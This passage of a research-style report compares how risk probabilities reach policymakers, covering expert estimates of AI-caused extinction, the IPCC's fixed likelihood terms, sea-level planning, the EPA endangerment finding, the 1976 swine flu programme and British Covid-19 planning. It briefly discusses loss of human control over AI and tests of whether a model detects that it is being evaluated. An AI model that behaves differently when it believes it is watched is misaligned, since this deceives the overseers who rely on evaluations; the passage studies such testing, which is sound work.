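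For a single year, 4 to 20% is far higher than Hubinger's estimate, which is about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the decade. Gladstone's recommendations were among the strictest of any official study. They included a ban on training models above a certain level of computing power without government permission, and possible prison sentences for publishing the inner workings of powerful models. The State Department said the report did not represent its views, and the government did not adopt the plan.

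Gladstone thus combines high estimates with strict proposals, but its method does not connect them. The writers did not calculate the computing limit from the 4 to 20% estimates, and someone whose estimate was 1% might have chosen the same limit. The muted political response also suggests that the size of an estimate matters less than the circumstances in which it is given. Hubinger gave his estimate in public, under his own name, after a summer of incidents with AI agents and shortly before an election.

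Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about extinction, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contribute. The first full edition, in January 2025, described the range of expert views instead of relying on his personal estimate. Some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. According to Axios, the 2026 edition concluded that current systems are not capable of making humanity lose control.

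This is the clearest exception to the rule that a famous person's figure displaces everyone else's. But the wording in the first edition leaves out how many experts hold each view, so a minister could assume that the three camps are equal in size, or that one is large and the other two are fringe. ESPAI's distribution of answers would help, despite the survey's low response rate, because it shows roughly how opinion was spread among those who replied.

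### The National Risk Register leaves AI unscored

The British government has an official scale that it could use to rate the risk from AI, but it has not done so. The National Risk Register scores each acute risk, such as a pandemic, for impact and likelihood. The likelihood score reflects the chance of a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the event that the government plans for, and covers five years for accidents and natural hazards. The 2023 edition discussed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy or society, and chronic risks get no score. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks, including AI, into a separate publication.

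The figures in circulation show why a score would be hard to choose. The table converts four of them to the register's five-year period, assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time:

| Estimate | Original period | Chance within five years | Band on the register's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% | 10 years | Over 5% | 5–25% |
| Hinton, 10–20% | 30 years | 1.7–3.7% | 1–5% |
| AI authors in ESPAI 2023, median 5% | 100 years | 0.26% | 0.2–1% |
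| Superforecasters in 2022, median 0.38% | Until 2100 | 0.02% | Under 0.2% |

The four estimates fall into four of the scale's five bands. Part of the spread comes from the conversion, which assumes that the danger is constant from year to year, although few forecasters think it is. The events also differ, since ESPAI's question included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. But an official's rating would still depend largely on which forecaster they chose.

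Classifying AI as a chronic risk avoids that choice. The category suits slow harms, such as a decline in trust or the loss of certain jobs, but is poorly suited to a sudden loss of control or an AI-enabled attack. An official who compares the scored risks will not find human extinction from AI among them, and could mistake the missing score for a low one.

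## What happened when climate scientists agreed on fixed words for likelihood?

The National Risk Register ties each likelihood score to a range of percentages. Since 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has done much the same with words, giving terms such as "likely" a fixed numerical meaning. Psychologists have tested how people read these terms, coastal planners have used them, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on them for one of its most important decisions, so there is far more evidence about how they work in practice than there is for any estimate of AI risk.

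### Likelihood and confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the rules that the Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports followed. The first of the two scales is likelihood, or how probable an outcome is:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
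| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". "Likely" means that the probability is at least about 66%, but it may be much higher. When authors know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give the numbers without the word.

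The second scale, confidence, runs from "very low" to "very high". It reflects how good and consistent the evidence for a finding is, and how far experts agree. It is not a probability. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and someone who knows nothing about a court case may both answer "50–50", but only the first has evidence. IPCC authors may use "about as likely as not" in the first case but not in the second, where they should describe the state of the evidence.

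Authors should normally give a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. If they know that something will increase but not by how much, they state their confidence in the increase. If they don't know whether it will increase, they report the amount of evidence and agreement, for example "limited evidence, low agreement", and give no probability. A reader who finds "very likely" without a stated confidence level can therefore assume the authors think the evidence is strong.

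Each chapter's author team chooses these terms by assessing the published research and reaching agreement, not by taking a poll. The team explains in the chapter how it arrived at each term, which Mastrandrea and colleagues call a "traceable account". Teams can use formal expert elicitation as part of this work. Because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, the guidance suggests that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. It also warns that authors can stay too close to the figures in earlier reports.

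This lets a reader who doubts a "very likely" look up the reasons for it, which the ESPAI percentages don't allow. But a team publishes one collective judgment, whereas a survey can show how widely respondents disagreed.

Fixed terms also make it easier to follow a judgment over time. In 2001 the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. It called the human contribution "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" (at least 95%) in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal" and gave no likelihood, as the guidance allows when the evidence is overwhelming.

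### What people think "very likely" means

The system works only if readers know the definitions or already use the words in the same way. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, with 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. Each volunteer read 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the words, and a second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the official percentage range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

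Participants' best estimates fell outside the official ranges 53% of the time when the sentence had no numbers and 41% of the time when it did. The errors tended towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely", which should mean at most 10%, was 33% without numbers and 17% with them.

Some of these results exaggerate how badly readers misunderstood the words. The official range for "very likely" is only ten points wide, so an answer of 88% counted as wrong, and the median answer without numbers was 86%. Some of the "unlikely" sentences were also awkward. One said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and readers who lost track of the double negative would have answered too high. But the table did little to help. Among people who could open it, only 6% gave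 a range for "very likely" entirely within the official one, compared with 3% of those who had no table.

The researchers then repeated the test with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. They randomly assigned people to read eight IPCC sentences either with the table of definitions or with the percentages printed beside the words. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of estimates that matched the official definitions:

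| Term | Words, with a separate table | Words with percentages beside them |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

Printing the numbers roughly doubled the accuracy for the two most extreme terms, which matter most in a warning. The change is easy to make, and it worked across languages. But 60% of estimates were still wrong even with the right answer printed in the sentence. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net that some people may have let their own views of climate change influence their estimates, although the researchers had asked them not to.

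The gap also varies by country. *Lost in translation?* compared the British and Chinese public and found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed more from the IPCC's definitions and from one another.

Budescu's more ambitious proposal is to change the definitions. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) worked out thresholds from the way people already use the words. About 40% of answers from Britain and Australia fit these thresholds, while 26% fit the official definitions. Budescu would also remove the overlaps, so that "likely" might mean 60–85% and nothing higher. This would suit ordinary readers better, but "likely" would no longer mean the same in new reports as in old ones, so findings would be harder to follow from one report to the next.

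Two Indian IPCC authors gave Verma and colleagues opposite reactions to the 2014 study. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider it carefully and treat it as constructive. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and none had raised a serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence, since people rarely object to a word they wrongly believe they understand. The experiments tested members of the public, so his point would be stronger if someone had tested those policymakers.

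The psychologist Michael Smithson, who worked with Budescu, wrote in *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* (Shaping Tomorrow's World) that the IPCC had amended its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 study. The 2010 rules encourage authors to print numerical ranges but kept the old thresholds.

### When a "likely" range becomes a maximum

Coastal planners need to know how far the sea could rise during the life of a road or a flood barrier. In its Fifth Assessment Report of 2013, the IPCC gave a "likely" rise of 0.28 to 0.98 metres by 2100 across its emissions scenarios. The University of Southampton's *IPCC sea-level rise scenarios not fit for purpose for high-risk coastal areas* (2015) notes that this range covers only the central possibilities, while people in crowded coastal areas want to avoid major damage under any circumstances. Up to a third of the probability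 lies outside a "likely" range, and for a flood barrier the chance of a rise above the range matters most.

Within days of the report's release, a news story in *Science* gave "a worst case of 1 meter by 2100" for sea level rise. Church, Clark and colleagues replied in *Sea level rise by 2100* on behalf of the scientists who had written the chapter. They said that nobody should treat the top of the range as a worst-case limit, and that there was too little evidence to put a probability on any particular level above it.

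*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) explains why the IPCC's range was hard to interpret. The IPCC authors took the middle 90% of the results from a set of climate models, but judged that the real rise had only about a 66% chance of falling within those limits, because the models might share the same faults. The summary for policymakers mentioned this step in a footnote to a table.

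Many planners seem to have recognised the 90% range from the models and missed the adjustment. Kopp and colleagues looked at eight national and regional assessments that used the figures. Four (Canada, Connecticut, the Netherlands and North Carolina) read the "likely" range as having a 90% probability. Three used the official definition of 66–100%, and only the United Kingdom's 2018 assessment used the intended 66%. If the range has a 66% probability and the rest is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of the sea rising past the top is about one in six. Someone who reads the range as 90% would put it at one in twenty.

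The misreading did less harm where planners also considered a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet, which the IPCC had warned could add several tenths of a metre to sea level rise. All eight assessments except North Carolina's made some allowance for it.

### North Carolina's two reports

North Carolina's omission had a political history. In 2010 the state's science panel recommended planning for sea-level rise of about a metre by 2100, and coastal business groups objected. In 2012 the legislature restricted the use of sea-level projections in regulation and asked for a new study. The panel's *2015 Science Panel Update to 2010 Report and 2012 Addendum* (2015) records that the state's Coastal Resources Commission told it to look only 30 years ahead. Stanley Riggs, a geologist on the panel, later told Coastal Review Online that officials had dictated what the scientists could do and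 whom they could talk to, which he called "outrageous".

Within those 30 years the misreading made little difference, because the projections for all scenarios are nearly the same until 2050, according to NC DEQ (2024), the state's environmental department. It mattered more for anything that lasts longer, such as a house built in 2015 that could easily be standing in 2080. The builder would have found nothing in the report about how high the sea might be by then.

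The N.C. Coastal Resources Commission Science Panel corrected this in its *2024 Sea-Level Rise Update*. The update covers the period to 2100 and includes two high scenarios from a US government study, in which the global sea level rises by 1.5 and 2 metres. The panel describes these as unlikely but high-impact, and says they can't be ruled out. A planner protecting a hospital now knows about the high scenarios, even though the panel doesn't expect them.

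### Low likelihood, high impact

The wording of North Carolina's update follows a change in the IPCC's reports. Earlier reports had mostly left the warning about Antarctica in the text. After seeing planners miss it, the IPCC put the extreme case in the main tables and figures of its Sixth Assessment Report in 2021.

Kopp and colleagues describe how scientists handled several ways of modelling the ice sheets, each of which gave its own probability distribution for sea level rise by 2100. The scientists combined the methods in which they had medium confidence and took their "likely" range from those. They then made a wider set of projections that included poorly understood processes, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs, and labelled them "low confidence". For the year 2300, under very high emissions, the method that includes cliff collapse gives a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the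 others give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. These ranges don't overlap, so averaging them would give a rise that neither group of models predicts.

The IPCC's summary for policymakers shows the extreme case for sea level rise as a dashed line and calls it a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline. It states that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions. The IPCC defines a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome as one whose probability is low *or not well known*. For this sea level outcome, the probability is not well known, but a reader who sees only "low-likelihood" may think that scientists have calculated a small probability.

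The IPCC also began to say who needs the extreme figures. Its 2019 special report on the oceans advised that the likely range is often enough for projects that are easy to adapt later, while those planning critical infrastructure should consider figures above it. PreventionWeb's *US coastal communities underestimate the danger posed by rising seas* gives the example of a power station, which can tolerate less risk than a city park. California had already applied the same idea in its 2018 guidance, which recommends a figure with about a one-in-six chance of being too low for projects that can tolerate some risk, and the most extreme scenario for those that can tolerate almost none.

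In practice, many coastal managers plan for a single amount of sea-level rise. *Global survey shows planners use widely varying sea-level rise projections* (Hirschfeld, Behar and colleagues, 2023) covers responses from 253 coastal managers in 49 countries. Of the 143 who used one of the standard formats, 53% planned with a single number, and 13% included a high-end estimate. The single numbers for 2100 ranged from zero to 2.03 metres. The survey can't show how common this is worldwide, because the researchers found the managers through personal contacts and half worked in North America. Engineers eventually need one number to decide how high to build, but it is a mistake to choose it before looking at the range.

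National guidance seems to influence which figures these managers use. In Canada, 84% used a single figure, compared with 24% in the United States, where 29% included a high-end estimate. Hirschfeld and colleagues warn that high-end figures can also mislead, because officials who treat an extreme scenario as a forecast may choose needlessly expensive and disruptive measures.

Scientists could also give planners a wider range with a higher probability. Horton and Grandey describe a newer method that does this, giving a "very likely" sea-level rise of 0.5 to 1.9 metres by 2100 under high emissions. The top of that range is close to the extreme case that the IPCC showed as a dashed line.

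### The endangerment finding

Unlike a planner choosing a safety margin, a regulator has to satisfy a legal test. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The Act requires the EPA to regulate vehicle emissions that contribute to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In December 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases met this test. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gas emissions from cars and trucks.

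The EPA relied mainly on assessments by the IPCC, the US government's climate research programme and the National Research Council. It adopted the IPCC's conclusion that human emissions had "very likely" (a probability of at least 90%) caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century.

The Clean Air Act sets no minimum probability for a finding of danger. In a 1976 case about leaded petrol, a federal appeals court held that danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can be enough. The EPA weighed the likelihood and severity of many effects of climate change, including heat waves, floods and smog, and judged them together, without calculating a single probability that climate change would endanger Americans.

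Industry groups and several states sued. They argued that the EPA had delegated its judgment to the IPCC and other bodies, and that it had never said how much greenhouse gas was dangerous. The appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments in 2012. The judges wrote that the agency was entitled to use existing scientific assessments and did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faced a scientific question. They attributed the lack of a specific number to the precautionary purpose of the Act and the uncertainties of climate science.

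In the summer of 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal the finding. Its main argument was legal, but it offered a scientific one as an alternative, drawing on a report by five researchers chosen by the Department of Energy. The researchers argued that mainstream assessments exaggerated the harm from warming. More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal, which Kopp helped organise. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger.

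The EPA repealed the finding in February 2026 on legal grounds, without adopting the scientific argument. It now reads the Act as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and argued that Congress had never clearly given it the power to set national climate policy. It also said that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would have no material effect on the global climate by 2100. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court.

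The IPCC's likelihoods played almost no part in the EPA's reversal. The agency did not replace "very likely" with a lower term, and by then the IPCC was treating human-caused warming as a fact. The EPA's last argument is about how much a rule would reduce the danger, which can't be determined from the probability that the danger exists, however well scientists have established it.

### Is the language too cautious, or too complicated?

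Critics say the IPCC's wording makes climate science sound less certain than it is. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) counted the uncertainty terms in IPCC reports and found the tone "remarkably conservative", with an average confidence of only "medium". They noted that communication experts wonder whether so much talk of uncertainty encourages governments to do nothing.

Counting terms can't settle this, because an average of "medium" could mean that the authors were timid or that they included many hard questions on which the evidence was middling. Authors may also state well-established findings without a qualifier, as the IPCC did for its most important finding in 2021, and this meets part of the complaint. The experiments support the critics more strongly, because a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% gets too weak a message even when the author chose the right term.

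The other main criticism is that people confuse the likelihood and confidence scales. Jebeile and Drouet (2014) say in *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC* that assessments of different kinds of uncertainty are difficult to combine. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) reports that in 2007 the physical science working group mainly used likelihood, while the impacts group used both scales. "Low confidence" is especially confusing because it sounds like "improbable" but means that the evidence is weak or conflicting.

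IPCC authors made a similar mistake when they called a rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet this century "unlikely" in 1990 and "very unlikely" in 2001, as if they had good evidence that it was stable. Kopp and colleagues argue that the real problem was ignorance of how the ice behaves. After surprising observations of ice loss, IPCC authors wrote in 2007 that nobody could assess the likelihood, and they gave no best estimate of total sea-level rise. Some scientists thought this was courageous, but others thought it would confuse people because the published ranges included some effects of the ice sheets and left out others.

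Stammer et al. (2019) made a related complaint, that the 2013 report gave planners so little information about levels above the likely range that they had to interpret the report themselves. The IPCC responded to both problems with its low-confidence projections in 2021. Kopp, who co-wrote those projections, says it is still an open question whether planners will use them better.

The IPCC has now used its 2010 rules in two full assessments. Its authors are writing the Seventh Assessment, which is the next chance to print percentages beside every term, as Budescu recommends.

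### What AI assessments could borrow

The separation of likelihood from confidence is the part of the system that would transfer most easily to AI. An official who saw ESPAI's median of 5% labeled "low confidence" would know that the number rests on little evidence. A survey doesn't produce that label, so someone would have to assess the evidence and explain the rating.

An expert panel on AI could also publish the reasons for its judgments, as IPCC author teams do. It could make its findings conditional on policy, as the IPCC makes its projections conditional on emissions, so that governments can compare what might happen with and without a given rule. MIT's survey of 24 AI risks did part of this by asking experts to assume either current trends or reasonable precautions.

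The likelihood words would work badly for extinction. The AI authors' 5% would be "very unlikely", and Hinton's 10 to 20% would be "unlikely". The superforecasters' 0.38% would be "exceptionally unlikely", and so would one in a million. The IPCC built its scale for findings about the climate, most of which don't require distinguishing 0.4% from one in a million. For extinction, that difference could decide whether a precaution is worth taking.

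The IPCC's rules would probably forbid assigning a likelihood to extinction in any case. Experts disagree widely about it and there is little direct evidence, so an author team would have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" without giving a likelihood. That would be fair, but an official could mistake it for a low risk, as with AI's missing score in the National Risk Register.

The treatment of Antarctica suggests a better option. A panel could describe a particular disaster and the steps that would lead to it, and say that the probability is not well known but that the panel can't rule the disaster out. This requires less evidence than giving a percentage. But the Antarctic storyline drew on physics, observations and records of ancient sea levels, which constrain estimates of how fast ice can melt. An AI panel has nothing comparable for a loss of human control, so it would have more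 trouble showing which scenarios belong in the report and which are only imaginable.

Narrower questions about AI suit the system much better, because researchers can repeat tests of what a model does, such as whether it detects when someone is evaluating it. A panel could assess such results much as IPCC authors assess studies of heat waves, and give a likelihood where the evidence is strong. It would have to work faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take more than five years, because tests of an AI model can be out of date within months.

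## How were estimates of pandemic risk used before and during outbreaks?

By the 1970s, health officials had past influenza pandemics to count (1918, 1957 and 1968), unlike people estimating the risk of an ice sheet collapsing or of losing control of AI. Officials still misjudged the risk of a pandemic, sometimes because nobody gave them a probability and sometimes because they misunderstood the one they had.

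### Swine flu in the United States, 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that some of the recruits had a swine flu virus. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and few people under 50 had immunity to it. Investigators eventually counted 13 sick men and estimated that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. They found no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

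Two years later Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the government's response for the US health secretary from files and interviews. On 10 March 1976 the CDC's vaccine advisers met to decide what to do. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they kept these numbers to themselves. Few expected the virus to be as deadly as in 1918, though nobody would promise that it would be mild. Over the next two weeks their private doubts disappeared from the official account:

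| Date in 1976 | Who | What they thought or said |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most CDC advisers, privately | 2–20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 March | David Sencer, CDC director, in a memo | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | James Dickson, health official, to the health secretary | Probability "unknown" |
| 15 March | David Mathews, health secretary, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
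| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, to the press | "Very real possibility" of an epidemic |

Mathews made two mistakes in his note. He wrote "will" about something that might not happen, and he assumed that a virus that spread would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. He seems to have doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that spread and severity needed separate estimates. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and the chance that a pandemic would be as bad as 1918 was also 2%, the chance of a repeat of 1918 was 1 in 2,500.

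A numerical estimate might not have changed Mathews's mind. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough to justify acting. He thought no politician could tell voters after a disaster that he had saved the money because the chance of a pandemic was only 2% or 5%. Ford's advisers also feared that Sencer's memo would leak if the president rejected it.

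Sencer's memo also combined the decision to buy the vaccine with the decision to use it. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and needed an answer within about two weeks, but the government could have bought the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread before injecting anyone. Russell Alexander, an adviser, had asked what evidence would make the CDC stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, and nobody answered him. CDC staff had a serious argument against waiting, since immunity took two weeks to develop and air travel could carry the virus across the country in that time. Neustadt and Fineberg thought a trigger agreed in advance, such as a second outbreak of a certain size, would have met this concern. Some sceptical state officials told them that their states could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of such an outbreak.

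Before deciding, Ford asked a room of scientists, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, for a show of hands, and every hand went up. One person there later regretted not saying that the country should wait for proof of a real threat. Ford then asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

By July 1976 nobody had found another case of swine flu, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely each week. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper answered that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, and Ford continued the vaccination program. Neustadt and Fineberg note that "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'". If the advisers had put the probability at, say, 10% in March, they could have lowered it to 3% in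 July, and Ford would have had a reason to reconsider.

Some of the experts did give numbers, anonymously, for an academic study. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated the costs and benefits of vaccination using a 10% probability of an epidemic. They found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the greatest net benefit, and that vaccinating only adults aged 25 and over would be worth the cost if more than 59% accepted. The study came out on 30 September, the day before the first injections. A Gallup poll had already found that only 53% of Americans intended to get the vaccine.

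More than 40 million people received the vaccine within eleven weeks. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, and more reports followed. On 16 December, before they knew how large the risk was, officials suspended the programme, partly because they could not describe the risk on the consent form. A later review put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the risk without vaccination, and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would lead to roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. Officials never resumed mass vaccination, and no pandemic occurred.

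Sencer and Millar, a colleague who had helped to run the programme, defended it thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake, and that $137 million was little compared with the cost of a pandemic. If the virus had been spreading, they wrote, the vaccine's benefit would have outweighed the small risk of paralysis. They also wrote that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, and that a member of Mathews's staff had raised it with the White House. But Sencer's own memo, which Neustadt and Fineberg quote, gives the 1918 death toll in its second point.

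An event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, so the fact that no pandemic occurred does not show that making the vaccine was a mistake. The decision to start vaccinating people without a second outbreak is harder to defend, and even Sencer and Millar call it "worthy of serious question and debate".

### Britain's planning figures before Covid-19

When Matt Hancock became Britain's health secretary in July 2018, officials told him in his first briefing that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and that a reasonable worst-case scenario would involve 750,000 deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, reproduces the briefing note and explains where such figures came from.

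Combining the two numbers into a 3% chance every year of 750,000 deaths overstates the risk of that worst case, because the 3% came from counting all three pandemics, two of which were much milder than 1918. Mathews had made the same mistake when he treated any swine flu pandemic as a repeat of 1918.

The planning figures came from classified risk assessments, of which the National Risk Register is the public version. For infectious disease they contained two main scenarios, with very different death tolls:

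| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from a new infection other than influenza |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 was an infection of the second kind, and it went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK.

The figure of 200 came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread much less easily than Covid-19. In 2013 an expert committee had told the Department of Health that another new infection was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact beyond that. Officials based their scenario on SARS alone, so a severe example became the upper limit of their planning, much as coastal planners had treated the top of the IPCC's "likely" range as the highest possible sea level.

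The two scenarios were not comparable either. In the 2019 assessment, officials left any government measures out of the influenza figure, but for a new infection they assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the outbreak. A minister who saw only the totals could not know that part of the gap between 820,000 and 200 reflected these assumptions rather than how dangerous the diseases were.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepted the advice of experts across the West that influenza was the greatest pandemic risk, but it criticised officials for treating influenza as representative of all pandemics. SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that a large coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable. Officials had also planned to cope with mass illness instead of trying to prevent it. Emma Reed, whose job at the health department covered pandemic preparedness, testified that nobody had discussed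 quarantine or contact tracing with her. For years the risk assessments referred to a national plan for SARS, but the government could not produce one when the Inquiry asked.

In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had already reported unease that people might take a reasonable worst-case scenario for a prediction. From 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, repeatedly urged officials to use the assessments to prevent emergencies as well as to handle them. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many scenarios. That was a real limit, but one more scenario, in which a coronavirus spread as easily as influenza, would have exposed the gap.

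The Inquiry also concluded that planners should give likelihood less weight, because a country should prepare for some unlikely events too. This is sound advice about events like Covid-19, whose probability nobody could estimate well. But officials still need at least a rough probability to choose which of the many unlikely disasters to prepare for.

Mark Sedwill, who was head of the civil service when Covid-19 arrived, testified that the government acted slowly because it focused on how likely the worst case was instead of on what would probably happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

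### What Britain has changed

The UK government began to revise its scenarios before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the government's risk assessment and advised officials to prepare a range of scenarios for each risk. The 2022 edition of the assessment included more general scenarios for pandemics and new infections. The Inquiry welcomed these improvements but called them a work in progress.

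In its formal reply in January 2025, the UK government agreed that planning should not depend on one scenario alone. It reported that it had opened the national risk assessment to more outside challenge and created a single Cabinet committee for resilience. The Cabinet Office's July update, *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), marks the recommendation for simpler structures as closed, but not the one on risk assessment. These changes are mostly procedural, and a better test will be whether a future assessment of a new infection leads officials to build up testing and contact tracing before they need them.

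### Report 9 and the 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on Covid-19, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which became known as Report 9. The team used a computer model to compare policies such as isolating the sick and closing schools.

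CEBM's *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020) summarises the baseline that modellers used to compare policies, a scenario with no control measures. They assumed that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others. In this scenario, the disease would reach 81% of the population, and deaths would peak after about three months. About 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. For Great Britain, that is roughly one death per hundred infections.

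Ferguson and colleagues did not expect this to happen. They wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders. The 510,000 figure is a conditional projection, a calculation of what would happen under a stated condition. Even if that condition never holds, a minister can use the projection to choose between policies by comparing it with projections for other conditions.

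The study's most important comparison was with the government's existing plan of isolating suspected cases at home without wider restrictions. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) reported that 250,000 people could still die under this plan. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced much tougher measures on the day the study came out. According to Malaysiakini, people involved in the decision told reporters that the study had helped change the government's position. Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, cited the study's conclusion that a whole household should isolate for 14 days if one member fell ill.

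This was a sensible way to use a projection, but Ferguson and colleagues said they had not considered the ethical or economic effects of the restrictions, which ministers also had to weigh.

Several early news stories stated the condition but called the result a forecast. Booth (2020), in the Washington Post, described the figures as "new forecasts" and then explained that they applied if governments and individuals did nothing. The Standard's *How UK, US is ramping up efforts to flatten the curve* labelled the scenario "Do nothing" but wrote that the scientists "predict" the deaths. Someone who remembers only that scientists forecast 510,000 deaths will compare that number with the eventual death toll and conclude that the scientists were wrong.

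People began making that comparison within days. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000, given the restrictions in force and the expected growth in hospital capacity. Some commentators presented this as a retreat from 510,000. Truth or Fiction (2020) checked one such claim and found that the article cited as evidence did not support it. Both figures could be right, because Ferguson had given 510,000 for a country that did nothing and 20,000 for one under lockdown.

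The figure of 20,000 was much closer to a true forecast, because the restrictions stayed in place. It proved too low, as the official death toll passed 20,000 before the end of April. This figure would have been better evidence for critics who wanted to show that Ferguson's numbers were unreliable, although they had accused him of overestimating deaths.

The projection of 510,000 deaths can't be checked against the actual death toll because it assumed Britain would do nothing, but researchers can check its inputs, including how fast the virus spread before restrictions and what share of infected people died. A fairer criticism is that the scenario was too unrealistic to supply the headline figure. Frightened people would have stayed at home even without restrictions, so the restrictions prevented fewer deaths than a comparison with 510,000 suggests.

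### How a 2% yearly chance adds up

The 3% in Hancock's briefing was a yearly figure, and planners often need the chance over a longer period. Other yearly estimates are similar. Marani and colleagues (2021), who studied epidemics over the past four centuries, put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 at about 2% a year.

A 2% yearly chance of a pandemic implies about an 18% chance of at least one in ten years. The chance of a year without a pandemic is 0.98, so the chance of ten such years in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, which leaves about 0.18 for at least one pandemic. Adding 2% ten times gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts a decade with two pandemics twice. In general, for a yearly chance *p* and a period of *n* years, the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

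| Yearly chance | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 40% | 87% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 53% | 95% |

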